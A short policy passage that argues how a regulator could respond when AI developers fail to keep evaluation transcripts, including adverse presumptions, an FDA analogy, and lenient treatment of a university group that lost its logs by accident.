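A developer shouldn't benefit from destroying evidence. If a rule required it to keep the transcripts and it can't produce them, a regulator could penalise that failure without proving how many tasks the model solved. The regulator could also treat the missing run as having crossed the threshold until the developer repeats the test, much as the FDA may presume that a disqualified laboratory's studies are unacceptable. That presumption would be unfair to a small university group that lost its logs in a disk failure and never had a duty to keep them. The regulator should instead give the group's result less weight or ask for the test to be repeated.
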